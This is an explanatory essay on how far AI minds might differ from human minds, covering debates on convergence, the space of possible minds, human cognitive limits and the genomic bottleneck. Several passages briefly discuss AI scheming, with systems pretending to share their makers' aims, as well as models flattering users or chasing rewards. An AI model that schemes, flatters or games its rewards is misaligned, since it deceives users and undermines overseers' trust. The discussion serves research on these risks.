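# How far AI minds could differ from human minds when their architectures are built for other goals than survival

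## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Its inventors based its basic structure on the brain. Many simple units pass signals to one another, and learning strengthens some connections and weakens others. Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, favouring whatever helped animals survive and reproduce while using little energy. Engineers shape networks over months by choosing a design, data and a numerical target. The target may have nothing to do with survival, as when a network is trained to predict the next word of a text or the shape of a protein.

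Researchers in AI safety, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about how much this difference in origin matters. Some expect a capable network built for goals unlike those that shaped human minds to work in ways people would find alien. Others expect any system good enough to succeed to reach similar solutions, because the world or the task requires them. The answer affects how well people could interpret, predict or correct such a system.

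### The exchange between Sotala and Cannell

An early and unusually clear version of the disagreement took place in April 2015 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In *Concept Safety*, Kaj Sotala (2015) offered the hopeful hypothesis that there is a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that good learners will tend to find it. An AI might then arrive at human-like concepts even by quite unhuman means. Jacob Cannell, commenting under the post, thought "hypothesis" was too weak a word. Cannell argued that once the criteria of success, the constraints (including computing power) and the dataset are fixed, there can "only ever be a single optimal solution", though it may have many equivalent encodings. Cannell granted that no real system reaches the optimum on a hard problem, because the search would take too much computation, but held that the range of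 possible solutions narrows towards a single one as systems approach the optimum.

Sotala answered that the argument applies to humans and machines only under two further assumptions. The first is that the same organisation is best for both living cells and digital computers, which Sotala thought unlikely to be literally true. The second is that evolution has brought the brain close to the best organisation. How close it has come probably varies by task. When people judge an object by sight and touch together, they weigh the two senses almost exactly as Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, prescribes. Sotala expected the brain to do worse than it could at abstract mathematics, which is a recent activity in evolutionary terms.

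Cannell had a good counterexample to the argument about cells and computers. The brain's first visual area breaks an image down into edges at various angles, and machine vision systems that learn from natural images usually develop the same edge detectors in their first stage. Cannell also objected that Sotala assumed, in the argument about mathematics, that evolution hard-wires a representation for each task. In Cannell's account, this is mostly true only of the older parts of the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, starts with random connections and seems to apply one general learning algorithm to everything from vision to physics.

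Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, from the same year, sets out the evidence for this view. In the best-known experiment it cites, published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the visual pathways of ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The tissue developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and worked as visual cortex, though less well than normal. A critic in the comments objected that specialised regions sit in much the same places in different people, that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces, and that many mammals behave in complex ways from birth. Cannell replied that such damage fits both views, since an injury to a region also destroys whatever the region has learned. The ferret experiment shows that cortex is flexible, but seeing and hearing are both ancient tasks, so it does not affect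 Sotala's point about mathematics.

That point did not depend on specialised regions. Sotala wrote that even a single algorithm has settings, and that natural selection would have tuned them to the learning that was useful in the ancestral environment, the conditions under which the human brain evolved. Another algorithm, with another representation, might learn abstract mathematics better but everyday things worse. Cannell answered the claim about tuning with "Perhaps, perhaps not," but accepted that genes give the brain a starting preference among possible models of the world, and that highly effective specialised learning algorithms seem to exist for at least some subjects. By the end, the two were arguing about how much ancestral tuning remains in a general learner and how much a specialist would gain by dropping it.

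Mathematics has since supplied some evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge wrote no conventional paper, but published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. As Sotala had supposed, unaided human brains were evidently not at the limit of ability in abstract mathematics. Yet Claude is a general-purpose model, not a mathematical specialist, which fits Cannell's view better. The proof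 also does not settle whether the machine works in a different way from a mathematician or is only faster and able to work for longer.

Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, looked for such a difference in published accounts of 11 problems on which AI systems had reported a solution, a disproof or a substantial advance. Ding compared these accounts with 58 papers by human mathematicians on the same problems. The AI accounts put more weight on settling the problem and linking distant fields, while the human papers spent more space on methods, assumptions, limits and questions for later work. This contrast is suggestive, but some of it may come from the different conventions of public AI accounts and journal articles, and it doesn't show how the AI systems work internally.

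### What a neural network is

Each unit in a neural network receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Suppose a unit receives 3 and 4, its weights are 2 and −1, and its constant is 0.5. The sum is 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. A common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit would output 2.5. Units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Before training, the weights are random, so the network does nothing useful.

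Five terms describe how it comes to do something.

- The **architecture** is the fixed plan: the parts, how they connect and what each can compute, before any learning. In a recurrent network, for example, units feed their output back in as later input.
- The **training data** are the examples from which the network learns.
- The **objective** is the quantity that training pushes the network to increase or reduce, such as the average error of its predictions.
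- The **learning rule** is the procedure that turns a result on the objective into changes of the weights.
- A **representation** is the pattern of internal activity by which a network, or a brain, encodes an input. Two photographs of the same dog may share few pixel values and still produce similar patterns deep inside a good vision network.

Nearly all large networks use some form of gradient descent as their learning rule. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, and the right output for the input 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller error. Gradient descent therefore increases *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8, the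 output becomes 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step many times, each time adjusting billions of weights at once using a small batch of data.

### Natural selection beside gradient descent

The way natural selection shaped the brain only loosely resembles the way gradient descent trains a neural network. Both accumulate many small changes that improve a score, but gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to improve it. In natural selection, mutations arise at random, and the useful ones spread because their carriers leave more offspring.

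Gradient descent also sets a network's weights directly, whereas natural selection acts on genes, which cannot specify every connection in a large brain. Cannell's essay points out that the genome can specify each connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, so the genes lay down the main regions, the rough connections between them and a few repeating types of circuit, and learning determines the remaining connections. Gradient descent therefore corresponds most closely to what an animal learns during its life, and natural selection to the decisions of engineers.

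| Process | What it changes | What it favours | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, and through them the brain's layout, learning machinery and inborn rewards | Survival and reproduction | One round per generation, some 25 years in humans |
| Learning during life | Connections between neurons | Accurate prediction and inborn rewards such as food and comfort | Seconds to years |
| Engineers' choices | Architecture, objective, learning rule and training data | Test results, low cost and commercial success | Weeks to months per design |
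| Gradient descent | Weights | A better value of the objective | A fraction of a second to some seconds per step; up to months for a full run |

Even the closer pairing is uncertain, because nobody has established what learning rule the brain uses. Cannell, who compared the brain with machine learning more boldly than most, did not consider the standard method of computing gradients in neural networks biologically plausible.

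### Inductive bias

A learner cannot determine from data alone what to conclude about cases it has not seen. For example, the straight line *y* = *x* passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added term is zero at all three. But at *x* = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. To make a prediction there, a learner must prefer one to the other for some reason beyond the three points. An inductive bias is a preference for some explanations over others that fit the same data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the notion to a 1980 paper by Mitchell, who used "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the training examples. The review also notes that a bias can be bad, since some of the available generalisations get every new case wrong.

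A bias can be mild or absolute. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a model that can only draw straight lines. If the true relationship is *y* = *x*², no amount of data will make the model accurate. In neural networks, the architecture, the learning rule and the objective all carry biases, and engineers do not fully understand all of them. In brains, the starting preference that Cannell attributed to the genes plays the same role. No single bias suits every problem. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible problem.

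The three points also show a gap in Cannell's claim about the single best solution. If error on the points is the only criterion, the line and the curve tie for best, and so do infinitely many other curves, since the added term can take any multiplier. These solutions give different values at *x* = 3, so they are not equivalent encodings of one answer. Choosing one requires a further criterion, such as a preference for the shortest formula. Cannell could fairly say that "criteria" was meant to include such tie-breakers, but then the argument would make a brain and a network alike only if they shared tie-breakers as well as data. In the 2015 thread, a commenter called torekp raised a related question, asking whether anyone knows which criteria shaped the brain and how far the best solution would move if an AI's criteria were different.

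More data narrow the range of curves that fit. A fourth point at (3, 3) rules out the curve, although more elaborate curves still fit all four points. This supports the sounder part of Cannell's position, which is that when systems learn from a great deal of the same world, their models of it can differ in fewer ways.

### Wiring, representations and motives

The question of whether an AI mind would be like a human one can be about its architecture, its representations, or its motives (the outcomes it tends to pursue). An answer about one does not carry over to the others.

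Networks with different architectures can have similar representations. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness with neural networks, cites a large comparison of vision models in which networks with markedly different architectures and objectives predicted activity in the brain's visual system almost equally well. This leaves some room for doubt, since two models may predict the same share of brain activity and still differ in everything else. Still, the comparison makes it hard to infer a difference in representation from a difference in architecture alone.

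Conversely, one architecture becomes a vision system if it learns from images and a speech recogniser if it learns from recordings, and its internal patterns differ accordingly. Work on Picbreeder suggests that the search method can matter too. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the small networks that drew the pictures changed by mutation, without gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the representations inside them as "radically different" from those that gradient descent produces in modern networks. This was a toy setting, and nobody yet knows how much of the effect persists in large systems, but it is a direct reason to doubt that the task alone determines the representation.

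A system's motives can be separated from the rest of its design. A chess program may score each position and pick the move leading to the highest score. If the sign of the score is reversed, the program will play to lose, with the same code and the same encoding of the board. Learning systems can be divided in a similar way. The definition of a universal learner in Cannell's essay lists the utility function, which measures what the learner is to achieve, separately from its learning algorithm and starting preferences. Another participant in the 2015 thread, Houshalter, concluded that an AI could understand exactly what people mean by "good" and be indifferent to it. Sotala was more concerned with whether that understanding would hold, and wrote the next post in the series about alien concepts, which a machine might form and a human could not.

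## How large the space of possible minds is, and what its size proves

People who expect AI to be alien often picture human minds as one small region in a much larger space of possible minds. This picture dates back at least to *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted to explore the space on two levels, by surveying what different minds can do and by working out which designs would explain those abilities. He cared more about the structure of the space than its size. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), he proposed studying a space of requirements alongside the space of designs, since a design can only be good or bad for some purpose, as a bat's hearing is excellent for hunting moths in the dark but no help in reading a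 map.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), which maps possible minds and fits all humans into "a tiny little dot". Around the dot are minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisable as people, then whatever those minds might grow into, and then everything else, including AIs too odd for either group. Yudkowsky mainly advised against generalising about all minds. Even if we count only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits (zeros and ones), there could be up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with about 301 billion digits. Each one is another chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true.

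In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described all animal intelligence, including ours, as "a single point (or a little cloud)" in the space of possible minds. In *The space of minds*, he placed language models, which are networks trained to continue text, outside that point because a very different kind of optimisation produced them.

### The argument and its premises

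Put together, these essays suggest the following argument, though Yudkowsky's essay stops short of its conclusion:

1. The space of workable designs is vast.
2. Humans share one brain plan and fill a tiny part of that space.
3. A different process makes AI.
4. So an AI will probably land far from humans.

Yudkowsky's number is a count of descriptions, most of which describe nothing that works. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, points out that drawing a mind at random amounts to leaving a large network untrained, which yields noise. Many of the descriptions that do work differ only trivially. For example, changing one stored memory gives a new description of the same kind of mind. Yampolskiy, who treats minds as software, concludes that there are infinitely many, but one can get infinitely many programs just by adding more stored data. There are surely a great many workable designs, but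 we can't tell from the number of descriptions how many *kinds* of mind there are.

Some general claims hold no matter how large the space of possible minds is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, so none of the programs in the trillion-bit space can do this. Yudkowsky allowed for such limits by claiming only that the space contains minds with almost any "logically consistent property".

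The claim that humans share one brain plan is better supported. A child receives a mixture of two parents' genes, so complex machinery that needs many genes at once works reliably only if nearly everyone carries them. Whether humans fill a *tiny* part of the space depends on whether one counts architectures, which differ little between people, or sets of learned connections, which differ much more. A human genome holds about six billion bits and fits easily within Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits. A list of one adult's 100 trillion connections, at one bit each, would be a hundred times too long.

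Yudkowsky also wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share ancient molecular machinery such as ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells. Phil Goetz, commenting on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, agreed that the space is very large but thought this was a bad argument for it, because the enzyme is only a building block. Sharing it doesn't make two organisms alike, just as sharing the word "the" doesn't make two English documents alike.

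AI comes from a different process than human minds do, but that process is not independent of people and their brains. In *Evolution of brains and computers* (2022), Solé and Seoane say that artificial networks resemble brains partly because the two converged independently and partly because simplified models of neurons inspired the networks. Gyges adds that developers start from existing AI systems and from data that people produced.

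### Where a search lands

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because it is about what an AI will probably be like, and the size of a space gives no probabilities. A wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, shows how easy this is to overlook. According to the entry, people share emotions and senses because of adaptation in the ancestral environment, and one cannot expect the same of "a random alien or AI". But AI developers do not pick a mind at random from the space of possible minds.

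Suppose there are a million workable designs and 100 of them are human-like. A blind pick would find a human-like design one time in 10,000. Now suppose training can reach only ten of the million. The chance that training produces a human-like design is 80% if eight of the ten are human-like and all ten are equally likely, and zero if none are human-like. If only one is human-like but 95% of training runs end there, the chance is 95%. Adding a billion designs that are not human-like and that training cannot reach would cut the human-like share of the space to about one in ten million without changing any of these training odds. A new objective or new data, however, might change which ten designs training can reach.

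A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because most possibilities are of that kind. Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked one such argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It holds that AIs will probably become schemers (systems that pretend to share their makers' aims) because so many different goals would lead a system to scheme. They applied the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions fail on nearly every other pair. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks learn to solve them.

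Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers changed a network's objective so that it also rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training, by contrast, reached 98.5% on new examples. So training has a strong inductive bias, and a change of objective can redirect it. Neither result shows that training prefers human-like solutions, because a network may add correctly by a method that no person would use.

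The argument still fails if all designs are assumed to be equally likely, because the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle's edge. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. "Random mind" is ambiguous in the same way, because giving equal chances to every program, every set of weights or every goal would produce different forecasts.

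A commenter replied that almost any way of dividing the space gives human-friendly goals a very small share, unless someone deliberately builds them in. The essay's author offered legs as a counterexample. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet legs are common among such animals because natural selection kept favouring them. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence weakens the further the count is from how developers train systems. That position is more reasonable than Belrose and Pope's view that counting provides no evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a search has some reason to expect the most common kind of result, but even modest knowledge of the search can outweigh that reason.

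Knowing an AI's training objective and data does not always give reason to expect a human-like mind. Gyges, who compares counting arguments about AI to creationist calculations that proteins could never arise by chance, grants that some training targets, such as pure mathematics, have nothing to do with people. Gyges expects a system to pick up few human traits, if any, when neither its data nor its objective contains human values. For AI built for goals remote from human life, Gyges therefore comes close to the counting argument's conclusion, but reasons from the objective and the data instead of the size of the space.

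### The view that intelligences are few and alike

The space of workable intelligences may be small. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* proposes that any system with enough computing power will develop the traits people associate with intelligence, whatever its origin. The essay cites crows, octopuses and primates, which evolved large brains separately and all solve problems, use tools and communicate. People can often understand and predict what a crow is doing. The essay argues that evolution would be unlikely to produce such similar intelligences repeatedly if very different ones were possible. It also cites ChatGPT, which strikes people as familiar too.

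Animals provide substantial evidence that different brains can support similar abilities. Solé and Seoane note that the lines leading to birds and mammals separated some 340 million years ago and produced visibly different brains, yet both groups learn associations, avoid predators and make decisions in similar ways. An octopus has eight extra clusters of neurons that control its arms with some independence, yet it performs tasks much like those of other animals. Solé and Seoane contrast these cases with the technology writer Kevin Kelly's prediction that engineers would create "artificial aliens" that have thoughts people cannot.

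Crows, octopuses and people all descend from animals that had to find food, escape predators and steer a body. Their similarity shows that brains with different wiring can respond to similar selection pressures in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence about a system under other pressures. Solé and Seoane write that shared pressures often explain convergence, although they also suspect deeper mathematical constraints, which would apply to machines too.

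ChatGPT is also a poor example, because it learned from human text and then from people's reactions to its answers. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* concedes this and raises the question of how to train a large network without a human slant. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) argued that training on the internet partly distils human minds into a network, and saw the human-like biases of language models as confirmation. A commenter objected that a model can learn to mimic human errors without sharing the thinking that caused them. On either account, the training text is enough to explain why a chatbot seems familiar, so its familiarity is not evidence that all intelligences are alike.

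Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had earlier given a reason to expect minds to be similar even without shared ancestry or shared data. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that any evolving intelligence will come across certain ideas, such as arithmetic, because they are far simpler than any alternative that does the same job. Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted in a primitive way, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. A machine that counted in a truly different way would have to be much more complicated, so a search that starts with simple machines would find ordinary counting first.

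Minsky's argument is better than the one from ChatGPT, but it covers only a few basic ideas. He called his arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. An AI built for other goals might not fit that description.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram reaches a partly similar view from the success of neural networks. He thinks the core abilities of brains and networks depend little on the details of their construction, and more on their size and on learning from the world as it is. Yet he also writes that today's networks can contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any human language. If so, two systems could work on much the same principles and still divide the world into quite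 different concepts.

### The pressures on animals and on language models

If the outcome depends on how the space of possible minds is searched, a forecast has to describe that search. Karpathy's essay does this by listing the pressures that shape animals and, separately, those that shape language models. The lists mix observations with guesses about what explains them, so the table separates the two. Reinforcement learning, a term used in the table, is training that rewards a system for successful results.

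| Pressure | Observation | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Animals: a body in a dangerous world | Animals regulate their internal state and avoid harm | They have a continuous stream of consciousness |
| Animals: natural selection | Fear, mating and contests over rank are widespread | Selection produced strong inborn drives for power and status |
| Animals: social life | Many species form bonds and alliances | Animals devote a huge share of their brainpower to one another |
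| Animals: exploring and using what they find | Many animals play and investigate new things | Evolution tuned curiosity and play to strike a good balance |
| Language models: predicting human text | Models imitate many kinds of writing | All later abilities sit on top of this imitation |
| Language models: reinforcement learning on set problems | Developers reward models for solving problems | Models have an "innate urge" to guess the task and collect the reward |
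| Language models: tests on large numbers of users | Models sometimes flatter users or agree too readily | Models crave approval, and these tests are the cause |
| Language models: failure is not fatal | Models' abilities are uneven | They are uneven because no single failure means death |

The list for animals fits primates better than animals in general. Most octopuses, for example, live largely alone. In the list for language models, words such as "urge" and "craves" go well beyond the evidence, since a model can flatter people without wanting anything. Karpathy's example of uneven ability, trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", has a more direct explanation, which is that language models take in text as chunks that usually contain several letters.

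Karpathy also notes that brains and chips are made of different materials, and that an animal keeps learning throughout its life while a language model starts each session from the same fixed weights. But Karpathy considers the objective the most important difference, because it determines where a system ends up if optimisation continues for long enough. Evolution pushed animals towards the survival of the tribe, and commercial pressure pushes language models towards solving the problem or winning the user's approval. This is also a conjecture, and it assumes that the objective eventually outweighs the starting point. For now the starting point still matters a great deal, and Karpathy acknowledges that language models remain rooted in animal intelligence because they are trained on what people have made. If Karpathy is right about the objective, language models should become less human-like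 as their training relies more on rewards for solving problems and less on imitation.

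## What survival goals and physical limits each contributed to brains

Karpathy's lists mostly cover what natural selection rewards in animals and what training rewards in language models. Brains also evolved under tight limits. They run on little energy, have slow parts and wiring that takes up space and energy, learn from a single lifetime of experience, and grow from a small set of genes. Some features of human minds come from the goal of surviving and reproducing, and others from these limits. A machine can have a human goal without the human limits, or the reverse. A chess program has the same goal as a human player but can examine millions of positions a second. A robot on Mars has to save power, as animals do, but does not need to reproduce.

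Goals and limits are hard to separate in a living animal because a limit shapes the brain only through its effect on survival. For example, a brain that uses more energy is a disadvantage because the animal must find more food. One can still ask what would change if only the goal were different, or if only a limit were removed. An animal without predators would have little use for fear, however large its brain. A person who could hold any number of figures in mind would not need to write down a long sum, whatever the sum was for.

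Many human abilities are side effects. Elber-Dorozko, in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, gives the example of a light bulb, which also emits heat. Someone who modelled it as a radiator might predict some of its behaviour but would misunderstand how it works, because it is designed to emit light. Similarly, people play chess with mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. A program built only for chess does not have to use those mechanisms, so Elber-Dorozko would be astonished if it worked as a player's brain does. The same reasoning applies to other evolutionarily recent tasks, including the abstract mathematics that Sotala and Cannell argued about.

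### Energy, wiring and speed

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw more than a million times as much. According to *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), each connection in a brain takes resources to build and maintain, and sending signals along it takes energy and time. These burdens grow with the number and length of the connections. Several studies cited in the paper suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring in nervous systems close to the minimum.

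Neurons are slow, taking roughly five thousandths of a second to respond. People recognise a familiar object in about half a second, which leaves time for only some 100 steps in a row, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip switches billions of times a second and could do many of the same calculations one after another, but engineers run artificial networks in parallel because it is faster. An artificial network can therefore share a feature with brains, such as parallel processing, without having the physical limit that produced it in brains.

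### Limited time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that many traits people associate with intelligence are ways of coping with three limits. People have little time to learn, a single brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. All animals share these limits, but AI systems often do not.

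Early humans would not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger. Even without such dangers, a person learns from less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion chunks of text, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without pause for over 5,000 years. People need strong inductive biases that point towards the right answers to learn from so much less data. AI developers can often collect more data instead, which is usually easier and more successful than designing good biases. The length of human life may also help to explain childhood, since exploring is most useful when there is plenty of time left to use the discoveries.

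Limited computation encourages people to break problems into parts. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest path in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they could not identify the goals behind them. Griffiths thinks this makes sense for a program that picks a move for a small expected advantage many steps later.

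A formula from AI research describes the trade-off. A thinker with limited resources should choose the computation *c* that gives the highest value of

value(*c*) − cost(*c*)

where value(*c*) is the expected worth of the best action that the computation identifies. Suppose a rule of thumb leads to an action worth 8, and an exhaustive search leads to one worth 10. If the rule costs a person 1 and the search costs 5, the rule is better by 7 to 5. If the rule costs a machine 0.1 and the search costs 0.5, the search is better by 9.5 to 7.9. The person and the machine have the same goal and both choose well, but they should think in different ways.

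Because people cannot copy their brains, language and teaching are valuable, and people need institutions such as scientific journals to collect more knowledge than anyone could gain alone. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be bad for a system that can first send its data to another copy of itself. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, so AI systems need language with each other only if someone builds them as separate agents that cannot share their internal states.

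Of the three limits, the one on copying most clearly doesn't apply to AI. The limit on data matters less for AI than for humans, but it still matters in fields where data are scarce, such as cosmology, and in products that must adapt quickly to a new user. The limit on computation applies to every machine. In a game with 30 options at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play ten turns, so even a very large computer cannot plan every problem through to the end. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each chunk of text it produces, so writing out steps lets it do more computation on a problem. This is likely one reason language models often break hard problems into written steps, along with their training on human explanations.

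Griffiths expects machines to be most like people where all three limits apply together, as in a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth. Most machines do not have to be self-contained, fast and general-purpose at once, so Griffiths expects them to have a different kind of intelligence.

### The genomic bottleneck

The limit set by the genome is easier to put into numbers. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls it the "genomic bottleneck" and compares the information in human genes with the information in a brain's wiring:

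- The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.
- The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections.
- To record where one connection leads, a list has to pick out one neuron among 100 billion. This takes about 37 bits, since 2 to the power of 37 is about 137 billion.
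- The whole list would take 37 × 100 trillion bits, or 3.7 quadrillion.

The list is therefore around 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if every gene specified wiring and the list left out the strengths of the connections. For the cortex alone, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the gap at a factor of between 100,000 and a million. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to hold its wiring. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connect needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

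In a large brain, genes must instead encode rules for growing connections. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Cannell took the same mismatch to mean that learning determines most of the detail. Zador, however, argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because animals function too soon after birth to have learned it. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

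Inborn skill helps young animals survive, so natural selection tends to favour it. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the rival's young will die in that month. Learning is an advantage when the world changes faster than genes can. For example, an animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

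Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether rules short enough to fit in a genome could encode much skill. They used a small network as the genome of a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two units in the large network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the improved weights. They used the small network's output as the large network's new starting weights and repeated the cycle.

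The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 weights and constants, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in its "genome". Before any further training, the network grown from this genome identified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for ordinary training. When the genome was about 1,000 times smaller than the network, accuracy was still 79%. In two video games, networks kept nearly all their skill when their genomes were around 3,500 times smaller than the networks themselves.

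Small genomes can evidently carry specific skills, so the bottleneck alone is not a reason to think brains start as general learners. This result doesn't establish how much skill human genes carry, because a compression of 3,500 times is far less than one of 600,000 times. The method also copies learned improvements back into the genome, which biological evolution cannot do.

The compressed networks performed better at the start but generally did not learn faster. A genome fitted to recognising digits slightly slowed the learning of a new task, recognising clothes. Compression did help with a simulated cheetah, which often learned odd ways of moving under ordinary training, such as sliding on its back. With compressed networks it ran normally and adapted sooner when the researchers increased gravity by half. A small genome may therefore favour simple solutions that still work when conditions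 change.

The evidence on the brain supports a mixture of specialised modules and general learning. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, which fits Cannell's idea of one learning algorithm. But monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. Zador's explanation is that genes supply a scaffold for recognising faces and experience fills in the particular faces. Humans take unusually long to mature, so learning probably fills in more of the human mind than of most animal minds.

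Genome size may not be a fixed physical limit, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. This led Zador to suggest that a small genome is useful because it forces evolution to find general rules. But even a genome 40 times larger than ours could hold only about 1/15,000 of the information needed to list every connection in a human brain.

Artificial networks have no comparable bottleneck, since developers can copy every weight from one model to the next. Zador nevertheless concluded that only a machine "structured similarly to a brain" could do what people do. Much of this argument is now outdated. Zador wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, but language models now converse, write software and prove theorems using an architecture that nobody copied from brain circuits.

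### Evolving eyes for different tasks

Griffiths and Zador both compare evolution and learning to two nested loops. In meta-learning, machine learning's version of this, an outer loop adjusts how a network learns and an inner loop does the learning. In one common method, the network starts each task with the same weights, and one step of gradient descent adjusts them for that task. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the total error of the adjusted weights across all tasks. Meta-learning is worthwhile only if data in the inner loop are scarce, as they are in an animal's life.

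In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved eyes in a computer simulation, where they could change the goal while keeping the physical limits the same. The simulated animals were spheres that could steer and change speed. An evolutionary algorithm bred populations of 16 for 50 to 100 generations, mutating their genes and favouring animals that scored well. Within each generation, every animal started with an untrained neural network and learned its task by reinforcement learning for up to a million steps. Its fitness was its average score over six test episodes. Offspring inherited genes but no learned weights.

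The genome had three groups of genes. The first determined the number of eyes, their placement, the number of light receptors and the field of view. The second controlled the pupil and the lens. The third controlled the size of the neural network and how many past images it could use. Together they allowed more than 10^20 designs, although each experiment let only some genes mutate.

The researchers set three tasks. In navigation, an animal had to move through a maze with striped walls as fast as possible without hitting them. In detection, it had to find "food" among similar-looking "poison" objects, gaining 10 points for reaching food and losing 10 for reaching poison. Tracking was the same except that the objects moved.

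In the main comparison, the populations started with a single eye with one light receptor and evolved for either navigation or detection. The navigators first developed many one-receptor eyes around the body, like the compound eye of an insect. From about generation 15, many switched to fewer eyes with more receptors, and they ended with seven eyes of four receptors each, covering 135 degrees. The detectors evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with a 15-by-15 grid of 225 receptors. They had 450 receptors to the navigators' 28, but saw less to the sides. Both groups had the same starting point and physics, so the difference in task is the best explanation for the difference in eyes.

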